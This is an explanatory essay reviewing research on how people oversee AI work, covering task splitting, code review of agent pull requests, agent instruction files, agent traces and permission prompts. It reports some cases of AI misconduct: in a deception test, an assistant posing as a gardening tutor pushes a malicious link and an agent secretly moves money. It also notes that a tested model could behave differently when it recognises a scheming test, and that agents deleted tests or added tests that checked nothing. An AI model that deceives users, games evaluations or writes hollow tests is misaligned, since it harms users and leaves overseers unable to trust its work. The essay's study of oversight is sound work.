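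These are mathematical results about how well-trained debaters would perform, not experiments with people. They also assume that the person judges the smallest claims correctly. The prevalence effect and complacency give some reason to doubt that, particularly if the person judges hundreds of tiny claims and almost all are true.

### Repairing programs piece by piece

Splitting a task can help people a lot when they know something is wrong. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. The programmers worked for a total of 177 hours.

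Some programs were as GPT-4 first wrote them. An AI system had divided others into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The researchers checked that this had not changed the programs' results on the test cases, so that any benefit would come from how the programs were laid out.

They measured the "assistive value" of a way of dividing a program as

η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt,

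where T is the time allowed. A division scores well if people repair the program both quickly and thoroughly. If someone with an hour takes a program from passing no tests to passing all of them after ten minutes, its value is 50. If the repair takes 40 minutes, it is 20. The AI system learned from examples of divisions that had scored high and low, along with people's comments on what had helped them.

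With these divisions, experts fully repaired 90% of the programs, compared with 56.7% without them. Non-experts repaired 63.3%, compared with 30%. Non-experts also reached a given level of quality 3.3 times as fast, and did about as well as experts who had no help. The divisions helped little on the easiest problems.

The participants' work suggests that splitting helped because it made gaps and mistaken assumptions easier to see. In one program, two special cases went into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing. Another program opened and closed a set of doors. After the split, one function handled a single door, which made it obvious that the program treated the doors as independent, although in the problem they affected each other.

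These results don't show that splitting helps people notice errors in work that is usually right. Every program in the test was faulty, and the participants' job was to debug it, so they had no reason to become complacent. Wen and colleagues also say they did not test subtle errors of the kind people tend to overlook. A report in clear pieces would probably help an officer who already knew that her average was wrong, but it's less certain that it would make her suspicious in the first place.

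### When the question disappears

In the study by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them, and gave its confidence in each answer. Those confidence scores determined which subtasks required a person. People had to answer any subtask that scored below 0.8, and they could change the other answers. GPT-5-mini then merged everything into a final answer.

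On average, the system split each question into about nine subtasks and sent 20% of them to people. The 0.8 threshold acted as a rule for which subtasks were routine.

The researchers tried this on questions where the model had been least confident. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 122 test questions, counting the majority answer where several people responded.

| Type of question | Total | People alone | AI alone | Split into subtasks |
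|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up and combining facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Understanding a long text | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and varied reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Specialised academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Splitting worked best on questions that required several facts. The model sent almost half of those subtasks to people, who could look up each fact on the web. People seemed to benefit on long texts too, but the model sent them only 0.5% of those subtasks. The score on long texts was the same as the AI's own, so there is little sign that people's answers contributed anything.

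The deception questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question about it into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model split that question into 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all with high confidence and sent none to a person.

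None of these subtasks involved judging whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so checking every answer about weeds would not have helped. Someone guessing yes or no would have got about half of the 17 questions right, so the merged answers may no longer have addressed the question at all. Other participants, who saw each whole question with the model's two most likely answers, got 13 of the 17 right.

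On some logic puzzles, the model also left out the hard part. It translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but made no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. On some science questions, it was at least 90% confident in every subtask, sent none to people, and got the final answer wrong.

The model's confidence was a particularly bad guide to deception, doing no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones across all the deception questions. Changing the threshold for sending subtasks to people would not have fixed that, and it could not have given them a subtask to check if that subtask did not exist.

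The groups were small, the participants were not specialists, and the researchers tested only one model and one way of splitting the task. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers, so it is hard to tell how much they deferred to the model. But the transcripts explain the failure on deception better than the scores do, and that explanation doesn't depend on the sample size.

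Xu and colleagues propose several remedies, which they have not yet tested:

- Identify the type of task first, then use suitable instructions for splitting it. For deception, the model would have to ask whether the assistant's behaviour in each section fits its stated goal.
- Show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, and ask about each section in order.
- Use specialists for questions that need expert knowledge.
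- Record how confident people are in their answers to subtasks, so that the final step can give less weight to guesses.

Identifying the type of task could fail in the same way. If a model classifies the malicious tutor's transcript as a conversation about gardening, it will choose the wrong instructions. Showing people the whole conversation seems safer, because they could notice a problem missing from the model's list. But it would also take more of their time, and splitting the task was supposed to save them time.

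### Pieces that still need judgement

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI agents could do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. This task is harder than any in these experiments. The agents and people would have to combine many studies into an estimate of the chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

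Current methods of scalable oversight depend on one person being able to judge each piece clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think some pieces will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. For example, researchers may study scheming in a small model they deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to decide how much the result reveals about a much more capable system, and experts may still disagree about that after the safety assessment has been split up to isolate the question.

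They also warn that tasks which look clear-cut can contain many small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret and present the results. Even a file name can matter, because if the agent calls its test "scheming_test.py", the model being tested may learn what the test is for and behave accordingly. A person reviewing the research would probably treat the file name as mechanical.

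Bowkis and colleagues say splitting a task is still useful if each piece is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

The condition is reasonable, but it isn't enough. Suppose people would judge a whole task correctly 70% of the time. They split it into ten pieces and judge each correctly 95% of the time. Each piece is much easier to judge than the whole, but if the answer depends on all ten judgements and mistakes are independent, they get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The gardening subtasks also met the condition, since questions about weeds are easier to judge than questions about deception.

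The pieces must therefore also fit together into an answer. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and think existing methods handle it badly when the pieces share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each suggest a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if they are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Shared causes made an error less likely in the earlier example of 50 necessary pieces, but here they make the whole assessment much less reliable because the studies were supposed to back each other up. Someone who checked each study separately could approve all ten without noticing the shared assumption.

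### Choosing the pieces

Someone or something has to split the task before anyone can check the pieces. In the book project, a program cut the text mainly by length. In iterated amplification, a person chooses the subquestions, though Christiano and colleagues expect people might eventually delegate this to a very capable model. Xu and colleagues' experiment shows what can go wrong when a model makes that choice.

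People may not be good at judging such choices by eye. Wen and colleagues showed people pairs of divided programs and asked which division would help more with repairs. The participants chose correctly 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4, after seeing a few examples of how repairs had turned out, chose correctly 78.1% of the time. To learn which division helps people most, a team should therefore measure how people perform with each. It may also help to have a model that has learned from such measurements suggest a division.

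A missing essential piece may be easier to notice. Anyone who read the ten gardening subtasks beside the question about suspicious behaviour could see that the subtasks did not answer it. But the participants' job was to fill in answers the model was unsure of, not to decide whether the model had asked the right questions.

A reviewer can test a list of subtasks by supposing that each one is correct and asking whether the final answer could still be wrong. The officer's report could be, because none of her six subtasks, which include extracting figures and converting units, requires anyone to confirm that each figure kept its unit between the survey and the table. A reviewer can't find this gap from the formula for dividing her minutes, because it divides time only among the subtasks already on the list.

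This test requires someone who understands what the whole task is for. It shows only whether the list of pieces is complete, so developers who review an agent's plan instead of its work won't learn from it whether the work was done correctly. Choosing the pieces is therefore a subtask that needs its own review, even if it looks like just writing an outline. A mistake in it can do as much harm as a wrong final answer, and checking the listed pieces carefully may not reveal it.

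## Which parts of AI-written software go unreviewed?

A pull request lists every file it changes, and on public projects anyone can see which files reviewers commented on. Researchers can therefore compare how much discussion different parts of the same change receive. They couldn't make this comparison for the public health officer's report unless somebody had watched her read it.

Suppose an agent updates the health office's conversion program. Its pull request might change the program itself, the tests that check its answers, a page of instructions for future agents, and a list of the outside software it relies on. Most reviewers would probably start with the program. A mistake in any of the other files could also do harm, even though they look like paperwork.

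### Tests beside the code they check

Production code does the software's work, while test code runs the production code and checks the results. A faulty test can hide a fault in the program, so a reviewer who skips the tests may be relying on a check that doesn't work.

In 2018, Spadini and colleagues published the first large study of how people review tests. They analysed more than 300,000 reviews from three open-source projects and interviewed 12 developers. Test files were no less prone to defects than production files, but reviewers discussed them significantly less. The developers said they lacked context when reviewing tests and that their tools made it awkward to move between a test and the code it tested. Time pressure and managers' incentives also discouraged them from reviewing tests thoroughly.

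Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six large GitHub projects, counting how many changed files had at least one comment.

| What the pull request changed | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Both production code and tests | 35.9% | 26.7% |
| Only one of the two | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Reviewers commented on tests almost as often as on production code when they had only one kind to review. The gap widened when they had to review both, much as people in the flight simulations described earlier monitored the gauges well until they had other work to do. This counts against the idea that tests simply give reviewers less to say, since the gap should then also appear when tests are reviewed alone. But pull requests that change only tests may be unusual. For instance, somebody may be reorganising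 the whole test suite, which would give reviewers more to discuss.

Projects also varied widely around the average. Reviewers of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, commented on tests about as readily as on production code, while reviewers of the code editor VSCode left only 236 of their 24,796 comments on test files. Because the researchers kept only pull requests with at least one reviewer comment, the percentages in the table would be lower for pull requests in general.

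The order in which reviewers see the files may explain part of the gap. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so a folder called "src", a common name for production code, comes before one called "test". Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found that files nearer the top drew more comments. In an experiment with 106 people, they also found that the odds of finding one kind of defect were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference for another kind of defect.

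Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for effects of file order in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. Files further down the alphabetical list were also slightly more likely to need changes in a later bug fix (61.5% for the thirtieth file, compared with 56.7% for the first). The order may not have caused this difference, because a file's name reflects what it does, and files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in other ways.

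### When the tests run by themselves

GitHub Actions, introduced in 2019, can run a project's tests automatically on every pull request. Reviewers who take passing tests as proof that the code is correct would have little reason to open the test files. Sun and colleagues compared comments from the year before and the year after each of their six projects adopted GitHub Actions.

Across all six projects, the researchers found no significant shift in attention between production code and tests (p = 0.54). They then excluded VSCode because its reviewers paid so little attention to tests. In the other five projects, the odds of a comment on production code, relative to tests, rose by about 39% as soon as projects adopted the service (p = 0.007), with no further trend afterwards. Excluding VSCode was defensible, but the evidence is weak because the effect appears only without that project.

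In Pandas and Spark, two tools for analysing data, the share of test files with comments fell immediately after the change, and in Spark it kept falling. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the typical pull request had almost no comments on its tests even before the change, so the number could hardly fall. The evidence that automatic checks displace human reading therefore comes mainly from Pandas and Spark. The study had no comparison group of projects that didn't use the service, so something else that changed in those two projects at the same time may explain the decline.

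Fewer review comments may also be reasonable. If the service now reports tests that don't run, reviewers no longer need to point them out. It would be a lapse if they also stopped asking whether a test checks the right thing, which the service can't determine.

### What agents' tests leave out

Reviewers of agents' work have more and more tests to read. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) report that 31% of agents' pull requests added or modified a test file in January 2025, and 52% did in July.

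A new test doesn't necessarily test the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of agent-added lines that ran during testing, with and without the agent's changes to the tests. In merged pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agent's test changes increased this share only 35.9% of the time in Java projects and 22.5% in Python projects.

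In 42% of the Java pull requests that didn't improve test coverage, the project's existing tests already ran every new line, leaving no room for improvement. In the rest, agents deleted 82 tests and added only 31. Existing tests were less likely to cover all the new code in Python, where three-quarters of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests that ran none of the lines still untested. Error-handling code was tested least in both languages, with more than 80% of the lines in the blocks that catch errors not run by any test.

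The agent that changed how the health office's program reads column headings could have added a test like this. A reviewer would see a new test and a passing check, and only someone who opened the test would notice that it had nothing to do with column headings.

Tests written by people may cover no more of the changed code than agents' tests do. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, some made with agents' help and some apparently without. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests ran. Dipongkor's results are therefore a good reason to read an agent's tests, but not to read them more closely than a colleague's. Both studies measure only whether tests run a line, so a test that runs every line without checking the result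 would still count as full coverage.

### Files that instruct agents

Many projects now include instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which list the commands to run, the conventions to follow and the folders to leave alone. An error in one of these files can affect everything agents later do in the project. In one case, the instructions specified a version of the programming language Go that did not exist yet. In another, a reviewer noticed that the permissions would let an agent read a file that typically holds passwords and send its contents to an AI company.

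Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in popular projects. They counted a review as substantive if at least one comment raised a concern about the instructions. By that standard, 71.9% of the changes had no substantive review. There were several ways to fall short:

- In 721 pull requests, nobody except the author left a meaningful comment on anything.
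- In 949, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instructions.
- In about 400, comments did address the instructions but raised no concern. People typically wrote something like "looks good to me", while AI reviewers summarised the file without judging it.

In 69% of the pull requests, the author changed other kinds of file along with the instructions, typically about four. Two-thirds of the pull requests added instructions without changing existing ones, usually in a new file, so the reviewer had no earlier version to compare them with. The true share without review is probably higher than 71.9%, because the researchers only included pull requests with a comment from an automated tool or someone other than the author.

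Yang's study doesn't show that reviewers neglect instructions more than ordinary code, because it has no comparison group of code files. Instructions may go without comment simply because reviewers comment on only some of the files in a pull request. In Yang's sample, 58% of pull requests had no comment on the instructions. In Sun's six projects, 64% of production files submitted with tests had no comment. These figures don't show that instructions get more attention either, because they come from different projects and one counts pull requests while the other counts files. A fair test would compare instructions with a code file of similar length in the same pull request.

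If reviewers gave instructions and code the same attention, more errors would survive in the instructions. Code that nobody reads still has to pass automated tests and other checks, but instructions are ordinary prose, and no program can reject a sentence for being false or out of date.

### What AI reviewers miss

A project could have an AI system review the files that people skip. Yang and colleagues tested this with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents had access to the whole project when they reviewed 446 of the pull requests. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about the instructions in these pull requests, and two judges counted how many of those concerns each agent also raised.

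Codex found 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%. They missed all 38 concerns about made-up things in the instructions, and caught one of the 146 about content that served no purpose. In one case, a person had pointed out that the instructions mentioned a folder that did not exist, but OpenCode praised the same instructions for describing the folders correctly.

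AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code, though their results depend heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools found 20% to 32% of the problems, and another in which the best tool scored 73% to 77%.

The low scores on instructions also depend on how the agents were tested. Agents got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised. Some of the pull requests already had comments from AI reviewers, and people may not have repeated them, which would have left the test with the concerns that AI finds hardest. Each agent had only one attempt, and about a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available. Newer models might do better, but a project that wants to rely on them for this should test them on its own instructions first.

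An AI review can also make a neglected file look reviewed. In the original pull requests, 39.5% of AI reviewers' comments on the instructions were summaries with no evaluation. A maintainer who saw a summary under each file might reasonably assume the files had been checked for mistakes.

### Dependencies and configuration

A dependency is a piece of outside software that a program uses, and choosing its version looks like clerical work. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that agents chose versions with publicly known security flaws about 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. Agents' mistakes were also harder to fix. The nearest safe version was a major upgrade, which may break the program, for 36.8% of agents' flawed choices and 12.9% of people's. Overall, agents introduced 924 of these flaws and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed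 1,975.

These error rates don't show whether anybody reviewed the choices. Most of the choices probably involved software that the projects already used, since *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new dependency. If a project uses a program to check version numbers against a list of known flaws and blocks flawed versions, its reviewers have a good reason to skip the version numbers, much as the officer could trust a conversion program that rejects figures without a unit.

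There is even less evidence about configuration files, which hold a program's settings. Sun and colleagues excluded pull requests that changed only configuration or documentation, and Yang and colleagues recorded configuration files only when they accompanied instructions. Reviewers plausibly pass over settings, but these studies can't confirm it.

### Pull requests written by AI

Sometimes nobody appears to review any part of an AI-written change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects.

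This figure depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Codex opened about two-thirds of the pull requests in the same collection, by Haque's monthly counts. In another sample, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests but 51.2% of those by GitHub's Copilot.

Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both. The results look quite different there:

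| Recorded review | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests by each kind of author, but they were much less likely to review an agent's work without AI. About 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on other people's work. Such a comment may follow a careful reading of the code or simply pass on an error message.

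The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. It also pools the projects, so a few busy ones could dominate the result. Milanese and colleagues show how such a comparison can mislead. In their pooled data, pull requests with and without agents changed tests almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing tests were 65% higher when an agent took part.

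### What a missing comment means

Someone may have read a file carefully even if it has no comments. Reviewers often read a file, find nothing wrong and approve the change without writing anything. They may also discuss it in a meeting or watch the agent write it. Duma and colleagues counted all pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell from the records whether anyone had read the code.

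In Haque's data, the typical Codex pull request with tests changed 133 lines and closed within a minute of opening, and 85% of those that closed were merged. Hardly anyone could read 133 lines that quickly. The developers may have read the code inside Codex before they opened the pull request, or they may never have read it, and GitHub's record would look the same either way.

A comment also doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the file well. In the study of file order, Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. This may be because reviewers comment most on complicated files, which tend to have more bugs anyway. But a reviewer may also comment on a spelling mistake and miss a wrong unit on the next line.

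Comments are therefore more useful for comparing files than for counting how many went unread. Sun's comparison is informative because reviewers can approve either kind of file without commenting, yet the gap between them nearly disappeared when tests were submitted alone. The 61.4% figure isn't based on such a comparison.

### Reviewers who distrust AI

Many reviewers say they check AI-written code more carefully than human-written code, which is evidence against widespread neglect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is one of two papers on the same survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. It reports that 61.1% required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. About half said they examined difficult logic more strictly in AI-written code. The share who ran or inspected tests to check such logic was 65.0% for AI-written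 code and 52.1% for human-written code. With AI-written code, respondents were also less willing to treat good test coverage as sufficient evidence and more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked reviewers what they had started or stopped doing since AI-written pull requests became common. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 62.5% described more active checking. One had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" (boilerplate is standard code repeated with little change). This reviewer now read both as closely as possible, because AI-written tests could miss important cases while making coverage look perfect.

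Respondents also said how likely they were to accept various changes without asking for an explanation, if the automatic checks had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
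| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Reviewers were warier of AI-written changes of every type, but most would still accept AI-written tests without an explanation, while hardly any would accept AI-written security code without one. So reviewers can distrust AI in general and still think of tests as routine. They may read the tests carefully before accepting them. The survey probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship, because the questions about AI always came second and asked specifically about further explanation from a human.

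Eye-tracking is more objective than people's own reports. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four short files, one of which converted temperatures between units. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

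Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for complex passages, but the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading, so the researchers concluded that people took more time without being more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

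Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. Khojah and colleagues describe one by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes another, by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

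Khojah's experiment also did not recreate the situation in which Sun and colleagues found the gap. Each pull request contained one file and no tests, so participants never had to choose between reading the program and reading the files around it.

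## What do people skip when they supervise an AI agent's steps?

A pull request shows a reviewer what an agent changed, but not every step it took. Suppose the public health officer gives the whole vitamin D report to an agent. She can set limits before it starts, read its plan, watch it work, answer its requests for permission and check the finished report. At any of these points she might notice that the agent's program treats every unlabelled column as ng/mL. The evidence so far suggests that people put most of their effort into the plan and the result, and much less into the steps between.

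### From plan to result

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers described four kinds of oversight, which roughly follow the order of a task:

1. Before the task, they set limits and write standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others used the default settings and had barely looked at them.
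2. During planning, they draft a plan with the agent, question it, and split the work into small pieces that they can test separately.
3. While the agent works, they can follow its log of actions or its written reasoning. They rarely did so, and most never looked at the reasoning unless something prompted them to.
4. Afterwards, they read the changed files, run tests and ask for corrections. They talked about this stage the most.

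The researchers suspect that the developers seldom watched because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Watching was also of limited use, because some developers found that an agent rarely recovered when they corrected it midway, so they had to stop it and start again. Some relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an agent running for unusually long, but an agent that misreads a unit would show no such sign.

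Developers read the agent's code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing could also mean rereading everything repeatedly, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change something else.

### Four shortcuts

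To get through this final review, the developers had come to rely on four shortcuts.

Developers who had spent time agreeing on a plan tended to assume that the agent had followed it. One developer said they looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. The officer's plan might correctly say "convert all averages to ng/mL", but she couldn't tell from rereading it whether the agent had done so.

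People take passing tests as a sign that code is correct, because test results are much quicker to read than code. One developer argued that people could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests. That position is coherent, but it means people must check the tests instead, and reviewers of public projects tend to discuss tests less than the accompanying code.

Developers skimmed summaries, lists of functions and the agent's explanations for anything odd, and treated that as enough. One asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were there and properly connected.

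Developers usually had to trust the agent when it used a library they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness, because agents produce output faster than anyone can review it all. At first, one of them saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. They resolved the disagreement by returning to the interviews to look at why developers used them.

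Nobody can check everything, but that doesn't justify these four shortcuts in particular. A shortcut is useful if what people check would probably look different if the work were wrong. Tests can meet that condition when they cover the likely faults, but a plan usually can't because it is written before the work is done. The interviews did not measure errors, so they can't show how often each shortcut fails. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and people who give agents longer tasks may behave differently.

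### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when the passing-tests shortcut lets them down. They had 36 people, mostly programmers of intermediate skill, complete six short tasks in the language Python with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

- In two tasks, the code was correct.
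- In two, it had a silent defect. The code was wrong but passed the automatic checks.
- In two, it failed visibly. The checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

Participants had to pass the checks before they could hand over their work. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

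In one task, the code had to add up members' charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled payments. The defective version ignored refunds too. Neither rerunning the task's example nor testing a cancelled payment would necessarily reveal this. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

One of the 72 tasks with a silent defect produced no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71 (39%). The researchers traced how far participants got in checking each task.

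| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A test of some requirement, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

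In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than accept the passing checks, but much of what they did could not have revealed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for, and one had it write tests and then ran them. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that the code was wrong. When participants did produce such evidence through a targeted check, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 tasks.

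Most of these failures resemble the search errors in the x-ray studies described earlier, because people never looked in the right place. The officer would also be looking in the wrong place if she asked her agent whether the report was accurate, then reran its program and got 30.8 again.

Some defects were much harder than others. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a timetable program, which merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. The overall rate of 39% is therefore weak evidence of how many defects people would catch in other work.

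### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Time was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so looking busy would be a misleading measure of oversight. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would miss a defect.

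How thorough people thought they had been was more informative than how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high thoroughness ratings did not check more than people who generally gave themselves low ones.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, since over 90% already did, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements and they recognised more of the evidence. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested there might be a trap. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though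 they now knew it could mislead them.

### Just after a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. This fits the theory of complacency, in which people become careful after a failure and then less careful with each success.

However, the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before any visible failure in the same round, so 50% is only a modest improvement, and most of the gap comes from the very low 9%. At that 39% rate, the six people would have fixed about four defects instead of one, and a difference of three could easily partly reflect who those people were. The gap still remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

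If the effect is real, an agent that crashes on one survey might make the officer look closely at the next one, but not at the one after that.

### Reading an agent's trace

Most agents leave a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and sometimes screenshots. Someone who did not watch the agent can read it later. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft Research to see whether reading the trace helps people find errors. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company, and the agent carried out tasks in a web browser.

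In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In another case, a participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

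The full trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers next tried three kinds of summary. Participants judging whether a finished answer was correct caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. This is much like judging the work by its plan. A flowchart with the steps "find ticket prices, multiply by four visits, compare with passes" would look reasonable even if one of the prices was a guess.

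In the third study, the researchers built a fuller version of the list and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people used both this version and the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
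| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people somewhat faster, but they got only two more judgements right out of 48. The paper's figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra mistakes with the ordinary display were rejections of right answers. The new display therefore didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them surer about the ones they missed.

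Part of the reason may be the green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got one. With so few participants, all of these numbers are rough.

Nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, which goes against the idea that people skip the mechanical parts. Participants often missed errors elsewhere. They seem to have checked what they could verify with certainty. Redoing arithmetic is much easier than telling whether an agent looked at all the right web pages. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

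An officer who behaved like this would recalculate the average, get 30.8 and be reassured. People may therefore check routine work unevenly, repeating a calculation whose inputs they can see but not checking the step that supplied those inputs.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval before it takes an action, such as running a command or deleting a file. It shows a person a single step they would otherwise have to look for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

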